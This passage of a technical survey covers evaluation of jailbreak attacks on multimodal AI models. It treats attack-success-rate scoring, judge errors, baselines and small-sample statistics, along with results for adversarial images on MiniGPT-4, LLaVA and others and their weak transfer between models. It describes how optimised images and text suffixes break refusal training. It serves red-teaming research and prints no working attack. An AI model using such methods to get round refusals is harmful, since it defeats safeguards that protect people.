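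On some models, spoken jailbreaks are a weak substitute for optimised audio. Chen, Song and colleagues converted five text jailbreak methods into speech, and these succeeded 9.1% of the time on end-to-end audio models, compared with 42.7% for the written versions on text models. One of the five was GCG, which uses gradients only to choose text. Its suffixes rely on punctuation, which speech software can't pronounce, and on non-words, which it can pronounce but which are lost when a cascaded system transcribes the speech.

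### Video inputs

The attacks in the studies above perturb only audio, even when the model accepts other inputs. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, also accepts images and video, but Dingeto and colleagues perturbed only its audio input. The viral video in their motivating scenario only delivers the sound.

In principle, PGD works on video frames as it does on photographs, provided that the model encodes them differentiably. Each added frame increases the number of adjustable values and the memory needed for the backward pass. If the model samples only some frames, changes to the skipped frames have no effect. Success rates for image or audio attacks can't replace tests of video attacks.

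## How success is scored

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge can be a word list, a classifier, a language model or a person. When Dingeto and colleagues attacked audio models, one judge counted 46% of the JailbreakBench attempts as successes and another counted 75%. The ASR also depends on which requests the researchers choose, how the model generates its answers and how often it would have complied without an attack.

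### What goes into the rate

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, compared 18 attacks on 33 language models under a single procedure. For a harmful behaviour $y$, they define the rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

The attack $g$ produces $N$ inputs $x_i$ for the behaviour, and $f_T(x_i)$ is the target model's $T$-token answer. The judge $c$ returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Published figures usually average these scores over a set of behaviours.

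The success rate depends partly on which set of harmful requests is used. AdvBench has 520 requests, but Mazeika and colleagues count only 58 distinct behaviours among them, because many are rewordings of the same request. An attack that works on one common theme therefore counts as many successes.

The answer length $T$ affects the attack success rate (ASR) when the judge is a word list, because a longer answer has more room for a listed phrase. Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting alone could change the ASR by up to 30%. They fixed it at 512 tokens because earlier papers had not agreed on a value.

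The sampling temperature controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next token, so each input has one fixed answer. Mazeika et al. and Carlini et al. both tested models this way. At higher temperatures the model draws tokens at random, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and compliance the next. A test at temperature 0 can therefore miss a model that would comply one time in ten. When answers are random, Carlini et al. suggest counting an input as harmful if the probability of a toxic answer exceeds a chosen threshold.

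With random sampling, researchers also have to decide how to count several answers to one request. Under the generous count that Geng and colleagues used, a single harmful answer is enough. If each of $k$ answers has an independent probability $p$ of being harmful, a request then succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each answer independently has a probability $p = 0.1$ of success, and a request counts as a success when at least one of $k = 10$ answers succeeds, the same model has an ASR of 10% per answer and 65% per request. Both rates are valid, but a malicious user who can keep trying cares about the per-request rate. A paper has to state which rate it reports, because the two can't be compared with each other.

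### The rate without an attack

A high attack success rate can reflect a model that rarely refuses rather than an effective attack. GCG, a text attack, succeeded on 69.4% of HarmBench's text-only test requests against Zephyr 7B and on 31.9% against Llama 2 7B Chat. When Mazeika and colleagues made the same requests without an attack, Zephyr complied with 67.8% and Llama 2 with 0.6%. GCG therefore added 1.6 percentage points on Zephyr and 31.3 on Llama 2. Zephyr's developers had trained it to be helpful and not to refuse, so a jailbreak had little to overcome.

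The baseline for an image attack is the same request with an unaltered picture. Schaeffer and colleagues criticise many studies of VLMs for omitting it. As an example, they examine a 2024 paper by Niu and colleagues, which reported that images optimised on some VLMs also jailbroke others, including LLaVA. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA one of the paper's example requests with no image, it wrote nearly the same harmful answer. The paper's reported success rate for LLaVA, about 25%, was also close to the baseline Schaeffer and colleagues had measured on their own models.

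The starting images may also have inflated the rate. Niu and colleagues began with pictures related to the request, such as a weapon, and one type of answer they counted as a success partly described the picture. Schaeffer and colleagues present these points as conjectures about why the two papers disagree, and they did not rerun the whole experiment.

### What each kind of judge gets wrong

Word lists are used to score success in two ways. One is to check for a forbidden word. Carlini and colleagues, for example, counted an output as toxic if the chosen word appeared anywhere in it. This rule counted Vicuna's retracted abuse as a success, though they found fewer than ten such errors in the outputs they read. The other way is to check for stock refusals and count every answer without one as a success, even if it is nonsense.

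Mazeika and colleagues tested a refusal list and four other judges on awkward cases. They collected answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, harmless paragraphs unrelated to the request, and harmful answers to a different request. Only the answers that refuse and then comply should count as successes. They also measured how often each judge agreed with human labels on ordinary attack outputs. All figures are percentages of correct decisions:

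| Judge | Agreement with people | Refuses, then complies | Harmless paragraph | Harmful answer to another request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal word list | 69.9 | 45.2 | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| GPTFuzz, a small fine-tuned classifier | 75.4 | 68.9 | 96.3 | 35.2 |
| Llama Guard | 66.9 | 50.8 | 99.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt from an earlier paper | 88.4 | 89.0 | 100.0 | 78.7 |
| HarmBench classifier | 93.2 | 95.7 | 98.0 | 93.4 |

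The word list counted about 72% of the harmless paragraphs as jailbreaks and missed more than half of the answers that opened with a refusal but then complied. A success rate based on it could therefore be either too high or too low.

Toxicity classifiers estimate how offensive a text is. They suit experiments that try to elicit abuse, such as Qi and colleagues' test with text openings, but a harmful answer need not be offensive. When an attacked model gave Carlini and colleagues advice on a serious crime, it began in entirely neutral language, which a check for offensive words would not flag. Classifiers for a wider range of harms can also score answers wrongly, because a text can be harmful without answering the request. Llama Guard counted as successes 27% of the harmful answers to a different request. Its designers built it to recognise unsafe text, whereas the test required it to judge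 whether the model did a particular task.

The HarmBench classifier is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to reproduce GPT-4's decisions. Its 93.2% agreement with people is probably somewhat optimistic, because Mazeika and colleagues had tuned the GPT-4 prompts on the same human-labelled answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the classifier and Llama Guard 2 on VLM outputs from image attacks, but dropped both because they frequently disagreed with the researchers' own judgement. The paper doesn't report how often. Schaeffer and colleagues also wanted answers that were useful as well as harmful, so the two papers may both be right about their own data.

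A general language model can act as a judge without special training, but its decisions depend on its instructions. With the prompt in the table, GPT-4 accepted 21% of the harmful answers to a different request. In earlier papers, some prompts gave GPT-4 a description of the harmful behaviour and others gave it only the attack input and the answer, so "judged by GPT-4" can refer to different methods. The provider of a closed model can also change it without notice, which makes old results hard to reproduce.

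The other judges are measured against human labels, but those labels vary with the instructions annotators receive. Mazeika and colleagues refined their criteria over several months, adding or adjusting rules when an answer turned up that the existing ones did not cover, so labels made under an early version could differ from later ones. In describing the labelled answers, they also give no figure for how often the annotators agreed with each other, so a reader can't tell how much of the remaining 7% disagreement comes from classifier errors.

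Any judge becomes less reliable when the attack optimises against it. Several attacks use the same classifier to search for inputs and to report success, which Mazeika and colleagues forbid in HarmBench. A weaker form of this problem affects one of the datasets used by Schaeffer and colleagues. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, helped choose the target responses by discarding those it did not rate as maximally harmful, and then scored the outputs of models attacked with those targets. An image optimised for those targets could therefore elicit text that Claude rates as highly harmful, even if the text is not useful. Their experiments on AdvBench, an existing dataset, avoid this problem.

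Judge errors make low ASRs come out too high and high ASRs too low, which shrinks the measured effect of an attack. Suppose a judge classifies 90% of harmful answers and 90% of harmless answers correctly. A true ASR of 5% is then measured as 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%, and a true ASR of 80% is measured as 74%.

### Four outcomes behind one number

An attack can disrupt an answer, so that it becomes incoherent or wanders off the question. It can make the model offensive without making it do what the user asked. It can make the model attempt a harmful task, perhaps incompetently, or give help that would really serve someone who wants to cause harm. By their definitions, the judges treat these outcomes very differently:

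| Outcome | Refusal word list | Toxicity classifier | HarmBench criteria | Harmful-yet-helpful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted | Success | Failure | Failure | Low |
| Offensive, but not what the user asked for | Success | Success | Failure | Intermediate |
| Attempts the task, with errors | Success | Usually failure | Success | Depends on whether the rater notices |
| Gives usable help | Success | Usually failure | Success | High |

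Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured how much more an attack can disrupt a model's answers than control them. They used Rahmatullaev and colleagues' attack to optimise images towards a chosen phrase, such as a web address. A pretrained network then turned each image into a perturbation of at most 16/255, which they added to ordinary photographs. They asked four open VLMs harmless questions about the original and altered photographs and compared the 6,615 pairs of answers.

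A text comparison found that 66.4% of the answers had changed. A language model acting as judge rated 46.6% of them as substantially or completely different. Only 50 answers, or 0.76%, contained any trace of the target's content, and two contained the phrase itself. Counting every changed answer as a success would therefore give a rate about 90 times as high as counting only those with a trace of the target's content.

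Liu and Lao argue that published success rates of 60% to 80% mix up these two events. This criticism applies best to attacks that try to plant a message. Most jailbreak studies already look for harmful content or the absence of a refusal, and Liu and Lao tested no harmful requests. Their method may also explain part of the gap, since they report that the second network partly erases the details of the target phrase.

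Liu and Lao checked their judge against labels from Claude Opus 4.7, another language model, although they describe the labeller as human. The check covered 110 pairs of answers, ten of which they had chosen because the attack had worked. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Raw agreement would be uninformative here, because a judge that never found the target would be right more than 99% of the time on the full set. Kappa was 0.77 for finding the target and, on 100 of the pairs, 0.64 for how much the answer had changed. The two models largely agreed, but people might have judged the answers differently.

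Schaeffer and colleagues use a harmful-yet-helpful score. Claude 3 Opus follows a rubric to describe how harmful and how helpful an answer is, then rates it from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone with a harmful aim). The researchers rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The score separates useful answers from nonsense better than a yes-or-no judge does, but it is an average rating, not a success rate. If the rescaling is linear, a score of 0.5 could mean that every answer was rated 3, or that half were rated 5 and half were rated 1. The rating also measures how useful an answer seems to a language model that has not tried the instructions.

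Mazeika and colleagues deliberately exclude usefulness from their criteria. A clear attempt at the harmful task counts as a success even if, for instance, the code contains errors, but a vague or very short answer doesn't. They wanted to measure the strength of a model's refusals separately from its ability, because a weak model that tries and fails has still not refused, and a more capable model with equally weak refusals might complete the task. This is the right standard for testing refusal training, but it overstates the immediate danger from a weak model, for which a usefulness score is more informative.

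### Sorting requests by function and subject

HarmBench classifies its 510 harmful behaviours by subject and by function. The subject categories are cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and general harm. The functional categories describe the form of the request. They consist of 200 standard requests, which stand alone; 100 contextual requests, which come with a passage of text that the model has to use; 100 requests for copyrighted text; and 110 multimodal requests, which refer to an accompanying picture.

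The form of a request affects how much a model adds to what a person could find alone. One of the researchers spent ten minutes with a search engine on 20 requests from each of several sets, and found answers for 50% of the AdvBench sample and none of HarmBench's contextual sample. Multimodal requests test image attacks quite differently, because the model needs the picture to answer. An attacker can't simply replace it with optimised noise, as Qi and colleagues could with their universal image.

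Pooling the categories can hide most of the variation between them. Averaged over 19 open text models, GCG succeeded on 54.2% of HarmBench's text-only test requests, but the rate was 68.4% for standard requests, 75.4% for contextual ones and 4.7% for copyright. Copyright makes up a quarter of these requests, and without it the pooled rate would have been about 71%.

Mazeika and colleagues use a different judge for copyright requests. It compares the output with fingerprints of the protected text and counts the attack as a success only if they match closely. If a model tries to recite a book and gets it wrong, the attack counts as a failure, although a comparable failed attempt in another category would count as a success. Because of this rule, and because smaller models may not remember the text, the low figure for copyright does not show that the models guard copyright well.

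Averages over models also hide differences. GCG succeeded more often on contextual requests than on standard ones against Llama 2 7B Chat (60.5% versus 32.1%), but slightly less often against Vicuna 7B (82.7% versus 89.9%). Across all attacks, average success rates were similar for every subject category except copyright, but Llama 2 and the GPT models were most vulnerable on misinformation, while Baichuan 2 and Starling were most vulnerable on chemical and biological weapons and drugs. In Liu and Lao's experiment, 66.4% of answers changed overall, but the answers from BLIP-2, which accounted for a third of the pairs, never changed, while the other models' answers changed at least 99% of the time.

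### How much a small test can show

Splitting results by category leaves few requests in each. Suppose an image succeeds on 9 of 15 requests. The ASR is 60%, but another 15 requests of the same kind would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

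$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of requests and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat{p} = 0.6$ and $n = 15$, the interval is $0.58 \pm 0.22$, so the attack's success rate on such requests might be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. Ninety successes in 150 requests would narrow the interval to between 52% and 67%. Even 15 successes out of 15 would leave a range from 80% to 100%.

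Researchers often sample several answers to each request, and it is tempting to count every answer as a separate observation. With ten answers to each of the 15 requests, there would be 150 observations. But suppose the model complies every time with nine of the requests and never with the other six. The extra answers would then reveal nothing about how it would treat a sixteenth request, and the evidence would still amount to 15 observations. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

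$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per request and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same request. If $\rho = 1$, the effective size is 15, and if $\rho = 0$ it is 150. With $\rho = 0.5$ it is about 27, which gives an interval from 42% to 76%. Qi and colleagues judged ten answers to each of 40 requests, so their 400 answers rest on 40 requests, or ten per category on average.

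Repeated samples are still worth collecting because they show how reliably the model complies with a given request. Schaeffer and colleagues saw rates move by about 10% in either direction across many VLMs from random sampling alone, without any attack. They point out that several of the differences Niu and colleagues reported were about half that size.

Other kinds of repetition reduce the evidence in the same way. AdvBench's restated requests are not independent, and neither are multiple questions about the same photograph. The 6,615 pairs in Liu and Lao's study come from 21 optimised images and seven photographs, and the few successful injections cluster on pictures that look like screenshots or documents. When researchers fit one universal image to a model, as Guan and colleagues did, an interval calculated over requests applies only to that image. To estimate how well the method works,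 they would have to optimise several images from different starting points and compare the results.

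## Results on open models by harm category

How much an optimised image adds depends on how often the model would produce harmful output without it, which varies by type of harm. Qi and colleagues reported MiniGPT-4's rates with and without such an image, by category.

### Forty requests in four categories

They tried their 40 hand-judged requests, with ten answers to each, alongside an ordinary image, adversarial images with budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, an adversarial image with no limit, and a string of adversarial text. The figures are percentages of answers that contained the harmful content requested:

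| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humankind | All 40 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 | 39.8 |
| Image, 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 67.0 |
| Image, 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 | 77.8 |
| Image, 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 | 78.8 |
| Image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 | 82.3 |
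| Adversarial text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 | 45.5 |

The last column is not in the paper. With ten answers per request, the published percentages are possible only if the four categories contain 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests, and if 50.1% is an error for 50.0%. The overall rates are calculated from those counts.

Disinformation had the highest rate in the table, 91.1%, but its baseline was already high and the attack added only 42 percentage points. Identity attacks ended lower, at 78.5%, but rose by 52 points. Violence and crime had the second-highest final rate and the smallest rise, 34 points. The categories rank differently by the share of harmless answers that the attack made harmful. Assuming that it made no harmful answer harmless, this share was 83% for disinformation, 71% for identity attacks, 68% for violence and crime, and 54% for hostility to humankind.

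High baselines also reduce what a malicious user gains from the attack. If a model complies about half the time, asking again is easier than optimising an image, but this works only if compliance varies between attempts at the same request. The category averages can't distinguish such variation from MiniGPT-4 always answering some requests and never answering others.

Over all 40 requests, the success rate rose with each increase in the budget, and the smallest budget accounted for 27 percentage points of the total gain of 43. The rise was less regular within categories. Violence and crime peaked at 32/255 with 131 harmful answers out of 150, then dipped to 122. Hostility to humankind, which had only three requests, fell from 73.3% (22 of 30 answers) at 32/255 to 53.3% (16 of 30) at 64/255. Chance could easily produce either change. The unlimited attack is also harder to compare with the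 other three because it started from noise rather than a photograph.

The optimisation corpus covered two of the four categories. Of its 66 sentences, 21 insulted one gender, 28 one race and 17 humankind. Qi and colleagues obtained them by prompting an early LLaMA model that had no safety training. In the two categories the corpus covered, the unlimited image raised the combined rate from 25.0% to 75.6%. In the other two, the rate rose from 49.6% to 86.7%. The attack therefore had a larger effect on the kinds of harm the corpus contained. However, the identity attacks in the answers also targeted groups that the corpus never mentioned, including religious minorities and people with disabilities.

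The evidence that the attack generalized beyond its corpus is weaker at small budgets. With a budget of 16/255, the number of disinformation answers rose only from 44 to 53 out of 90, which could be due to chance. The rate for violence and crime rose by 30 points at the same budget, a much clearer effect.

Qi and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept and acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for judging such answers by hand. Forty requests are enough to show that the image had a large effect on MiniGPT-4, but too few to rank the four categories with any confidence. The figure for hostility to humankind is close to anecdotal.

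### Automated tests on more prompts

Qi and colleagues also ran two larger tests that relied on automatic judges. The first, with its 1,225 text openings, covered two VLMs besides MiniGPT-4. InstructBLIP, like MiniGPT-4, uses Vicuna. The other was a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, which has much stronger refusal training. The judge was Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity and related attributes. The table gives the percentage of continuations that it flagged for at least one of six attributes:

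| Image | MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) | InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | LLaVA (Llama 2 Chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| Adversarial, 16/255 | 53.6 | 61.3 | 30.3 |
| Adversarial, 32/255 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 52.3 |
| Adversarial, 64/255 | 67.2 | 59.9 | 51.5 |
| Adversarial, no limit | 66.0 | 55.7 | 50.6 |

On InstructBLIP, the smallest budget gave the highest rate and the unlimited attack gave the lowest. The attacked model's standard deviations over three repetitions were 3 to 5 points, so the four budgets may be equally effective. On the two Vicuna models, changes of at most 16/255 produced most of the available effect. The Llama 2 version needed a larger change.

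A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged fewer of MiniGPT-4's continuations than Perspective did: 29.1% with the ordinary image and 61.0% with the adversarial image made with no perturbation limit. The increase was nearly the same under both classifiers, at 31.9 points for Detoxify and 31.2 for Perspective.

The second test used 1,000 messages from an existing collection in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues chose conversations that the collection rated among the least harmless, and gave MiniGPT-4 the opening message of each. Three tools scored the answers. OpenAI's Moderation API and the ToxiGen classifier flag harmful text, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project scores how good a reply is, so a low score counts as a flag. The figures are percentages of flagged answers:

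| Judge | Ordinary image | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 9.4 | 20.8 | 24.7 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| OpenAssistant reward model | 36.3 | 50.6 | 56.5 | 43.7 | 48.2 |
| ToxiGen classifier | 7.8 | 19.0 | 26.1 | 19.1 | 21.0 |

The 32/255 image had the highest rate on all three tools. These results are not independent evidence that 32/255 is the ideal budget, because the tools scored the same answers and a single lucky optimisation run would raise all three rates. On the toxic text openings, the 64/255 image did better on the same model.

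The moderation tool also sorts flagged answers by category. With the 32/255 image, harassment rose from 5.1% to 17.5% of answers, violence from 8.2% to 17.0% and hate from 2.4% to 10.7%, all categories close to the content of the corpus. Qi and colleagues point to sexual content and instructions for self-harm, which the corpus did not contain, as further signs that the jailbreak is universal. Sexual content rose from 18 to 26 answers in 1,000 and self-harm instructions from none to eight. Both increased, as they expected, but by far less than harassment.

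The automated tests can't confirm the most striking result of the manual test, that the image unlocks disinformation. None of the moderation categories covers disinformation, and a toxicity classifier would not flag a false claim in polite language. The evidence for this result is mainly the researchers' own reading of the answers to nine requests.

### The same corpus, attacked through text

For comparison, Qi and colleagues replaced the image with 32 adversarial text tokens, as many as MiniGPT-4 uses to represent an image. The text search took about twelve times as much computation but ended with a higher loss than even the image attack with the tightest perturbation budget.

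The gap in jailbreak success between the text and image attacks varied a lot by test. Over the 40 requests, the text attack raised the success rate only from 39.8% to 45.5%, whereas the weakest image attack (16/255) reached 67.0%. The text attack's average combines a rise on identity attacks with a fall on violence and crime. On disinformation, the text attack did better than the 16/255 image, with 68.9% against 58.9%. On the toxic text openings, the two were nearly level according to Perspective, at 54.8% for text and 53.6% for the image. The image attack was clearly stronger only when it had a larger perturbation budget or on requests about violence.

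Qi and colleagues adapted their text attack from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, and warned that better text search might narrow the gap between image and text attacks. In the HarmBench comparison, Mazeika and colleagues later found that AutoPrompt succeeded on 43.8% of test requests and GCG on 54.2%, averaged over open text models. On a later version of the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, the rates were 43.8% and 65.6%. These attacks optimized a separate string for each request, so the rates don't carry over to a universal string. But they suggest that part of the image attack's advantage in 2023 came from comparing it with a weak text attack.

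### What a rate of 100% measures

Carlini and colleagues report that PGD succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. Qi and colleagues' strongest image succeeded between 63% and 91% of the time on MiniGPT-4, depending on the harm category. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things.

Carlini and colleagues optimised for a toxic phrase and then checked the answer for the same phrase, so a run that reaches a low enough loss will almost always pass. Qi and colleagues did not use their test requests in the optimisation, and a person had to judge the answer harmful in the way the request intended.

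The prompts also differ. Carlini and colleagues used ordinary queries, so the model usually had no harmful request to refuse. A model that swears in reply to an innocent question has misbehaved, but it hasn't given help it should have refused. The paper gives examples of harmful requests but no success rate for them. In one, the model wrote a polite letter when asked for a vicious one to a neighbour, but wrote an abusive letter when the request came with an adversarial image.

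A rate of 100% here means that, for each phrase and query tested, PGD found within 500 steps an image that makes the model produce the phrase. The rate doesn't measure universality, so it doesn't predict how often one image would work on a list of dangerous requests.

Every run succeeded, so the models can be distinguished only by how much the image had to change. LLaVA needed the smallest change, but the two versions of MiniGPT-4 are a more informative comparison because one uses a language model trained on example instructions and the other uses one trained on human preferences, the stage that usually teaches refusal. Their average $\ell_2$ distortions were 2.51 and 2.71, with spreads of 1.45 and 2.12, so preference training made no detectable difference to how much the image had to change.

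How a developer connects the image encoder to the language model may matter more. MiniGPT-4 compresses image features with an intermediate network and leaves Vicuna's weights unchanged, while LLaVA passes the features through one matrix and trains Vicuna further. Either difference could explain why smaller image changes were enough to jailbreak LLaVA, but the experiment varied both at once.

### Requests that depend on the picture

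HarmBench's multimodal requests, such as a photograph of a lock with a question about how to defeat it, are a harder test because the attacker has to leave the picture usable and the model's answer has to attempt the task.

Mazeika and colleagues compared PGD, an adversarial patch, the plain request, and Render Text, a baseline that puts words into the image. They describe success as relatively high for the attacks that use PGD and low for Render Text. This suggests that putting a request in the image is not enough to get round these models' refusals, and that the PGD attacks succeed mainly because of the optimisation.

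The open models in the comparison, InstructBLIP, LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, were easy targets. Mazeika and colleagues note that the developers used no specific safety measures in training them, although the models did refuse some direct requests for extreme behaviour. A high PGD success rate on these models is evidence that optimisation overcomes the refusals a VLM inherits from its language model, but it is little evidence about refusals that developers train on images and text together.

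### Stronger refusals and newer models

The LLaVA version built on Llama 2 Chat is the best test in these studies of whether stronger refusal training helps. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat on instructions and then, over several rounds, on human preferences and on data from people trying to elicit harm. LLaVA's usual training changes the language model's weights while adding vision, but Qi and colleagues kept them fixed, so visual fine-tuning could not have eroded the refusals.

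With an ordinary image, the Llama 2 version produced toxic continuations about a quarter as often as MiniGPT-4 did. With each model's most effective adversarial image, the rates were closer, at 52.3% for the Llama 2 version and 67.2% for MiniGPT-4. Stronger training therefore lowered the rate for ordinary images far more than the rate under attack. It still helped at the smallest perturbation budget, where the Llama 2 version reached 30.3% and the other two models exceeded 50%. That difference would hinder a third party who has to keep an image inconspicuous, but a malicious user could use a larger budget.

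The same language model seems to resist text attacks better than image attacks. In HarmBench, GCG succeeded on 30.3% of requests against the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, less than half its rate against Vicuna of the same size. This comparison between text and image attacks is only suggestive, because HarmBench counts attempts at harmful tasks while Qi and colleagues' test counts offensive continuations. Qi and colleagues did not repeat their 40 requests on the Llama 2 model, and its rates for disinformation or violence could differ greatly from its rate for toxic language.

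All these models date from 2023. Refusal training has changed since then, and some developers now include harmful combinations of image and text in their safety data, which should lower the rate of harmful answers without an attack. It is harder to say whether this also lowers the rate under PGD, because several later attack studies used the old models. Geng and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 in 2025, and Guan and colleagues used MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA in 2026. In 2024, Rando and colleagues attacked Chameleon, an early-fusion model with a newer design, and raised harmful answers from 2.5% to about half even when the model tokenised images normally. Chameleon is only one model, and an unusually cautious one, but the pattern matches the Llama 2 result. Together, the two results give some reason to expect that better refusal training alone would do little to hinder a white-box attacker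 with no pixel limit. Confirming this on a current open VLM would require running the same requests with an ordinary picture and with an optimised one, and scoring both sets of answers with the same judge.

### Lost accuracy is a separate result

Some studies of newer open models measure a different failure, the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (December 2025) applied PGD to LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate without an attack but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger perturbation budgets.

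This attack was untargeted, so it aimed for any wrong answer rather than a chosen text. Refusal training has little bearing on it because the questions were harmless, and a model that miscounts the people in a photograph hasn't complied with a harmful request. An image can ruin a model's perception without weakening its refusals, and a jailbreak image can work on a model that still describes ordinary pictures well.

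Baseline differences also complicate the smaller loss, as they do jailbreak rates, but in the opposite direction. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly can lose at most 40 percentage points, compared with 70 for a model that answers 70% correctly. Llama 3.2 Vision may therefore appear more robust partly because it has less accuracy to lose, and the result is not evidence that it resists jailbreaks better than LLaVA does.

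## Transfer to models whose weights the attacker lacks

An attacker who has neither a model's weights nor the token probabilities needed to estimate its gradient has to rely on transfer. The attacker optimises an image on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target, and hopes the image also works on the target.

In 2023 there were good reasons to expect jailbreak images to transfer to models whose weights the attacker lacks. Adversarial images made for one image classifier often fool others. Zou and colleagues, who introduced GCG, also reported that text strings optimised on open models jailbroke the closed models GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. The evidence on text is disputed, for example by Meade, Patel and Reddy's 2024 paper *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. For jailbreak images, the broadest study found almost no transfer.

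### More than 40 models

Schaeffer and colleagues attacked or tested over 40 open VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a collection of several dozen VLMs that differ in image encoder, language model and training data. The researchers added 18 more by combining six newer language models with three choices of image encoder. This let them study which shared components, if any, help an adversarial image transfer between models.

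They first attacked 30 models one at a time, for 50,000 steps each. They used the Adam optimiser and report no perturbation budget, so the attack uses the gradient as PGD does, but doesn't take signed steps or project the image back onto a budget. Every optimised image jailbroke the model it was made for. On the other models, the harmful-yet-helpful score stayed close to that of the unoptimised starting image. It made no difference whether the attacked model shared an image encoder or a language model with the model the image was tested on, whether the language model had received safety training, which of three text datasets supplied the targets, or whether the image started as noise or as a photograph.

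Attacking several models at once sometimes improves transfer between image classifiers, so the researchers also optimised single images against eight VLMs together, using three different sets of eight. Each image jailbroke all eight of its models on requests not used in the optimisation, but none jailbroke a model outside its set. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one and reached about the same loss.

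A negative result like this can mean either that the models resisted or that the attack was poor, as the weak text attacks of 2023 showed. Here the attack worked on the models it was optimised for, so the failure was in transfer. But the result covers only one optimisation method. Schaeffer and colleagues say that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, that a different method might have changed their findings, and that they do not claim transferable image jailbreaks don't exist.

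### Partial transfer between near relatives

They then tested transfer where it should be easiest, between models that differ only in their training data. Four Prismatic models started from the same encoder, the same copy of Vicuna and the same random projector weights. One was trained on the LLaVA-1.5 data, and the other three on that data plus one or both of two further datasets. An image optimised on the first model raised the harmful-yet-helpful score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The attacked model reached about 87.5%. If it also started near 15%, the image's effect on the other three was about a third to three-fifths as large.

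In a second experiment, the researchers attacked a model after one epoch of training (one pass through the training data) and tried the same image on later versions of that model, after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs. The effect shrank as training went on. After three epochs the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% with no attack.

In the third experiment, an image optimised on a model trained in one stage had no effect on a model trained in two stages, even though both had started from identical components. LLaVA's developers use two stages, training the projector alone first and then together with the language model. Prismatic's developers had found that a single joint stage works equally well.

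These variants and the base model are nine closely related models. When the group attacked eight of them together and tested the attack on the ninth, the score was close to its maximum for every target except the two-stage model, where attacking the other eight didn't help. The researchers say they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so their results can't be used to predict which pairs of models are similar enough for an attack to transfer.

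An outsider has no such set of related models for a closed model developed in private. The finding matters more for companies that train an open model further and sell access to the result, because their customers can download the original. Further training appears to weaken an image's effect without always removing it, but the experiments used ordinary visual training, and extra refusal training might act differently.

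### Two explanations

Schaeffer and colleagues offer two suggestions about why transfer fails, and treat neither as established. The first is that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. Their images had 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, which allows

$$256^{512 \times 512 \times 3} \approx 10^{1{,}900{,}000}$$

different images. A GCG string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 allows only about $10^{104}$. With so many images available, a very large number of them probably jailbreak any given model. The optimiser stops at one of these, and nothing in the loss favours an image that would also work on a model the loss never included. This would explain why eight models were as easy to attack as one: eight models still constrain the image very little.

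The number of adjustable values in an image can't be the whole explanation for poor transfer, because adversarial images for classifiers also have many and yet often transfer. A direct test would vary how many values the optimiser may change, keep the models and the judge fixed, and measure whether transfer changes. Comparing images with short text strings on the same VLMs would be less informative. If the strings transferred better, the reason could be either their small search space or that text never passes through the image encoder or the projector.

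The second suggestion concerns how image features enter the language model. The two-stage recipe adjusts the projector before changing the language model, so joint training starts from a different projector. If that difference alone blocks transfer, the image must depend on how its particular projector translates visual features into the language model's vectors. Two models with the same encoder and language model could then still receive quite different vectors from the same picture.

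But the two-stage model also received extra training, and the experiment with later epochs showed that extra training weakens transfer by itself. The experiment with eight relatives makes this less likely to be the full reason, since the image transferred well to the model trained for three epochs but not to the two-stage one. A cleaner test would be to train pairs of VLMs that differ only in the projector's random starting weights. If images failed to transfer between them, neither the data nor the amount of training could be the cause.

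The two suggestions are compatible. A large search space may let the optimiser settle on an image that exploits the details of one projector.

### Toxic language transfers more easily

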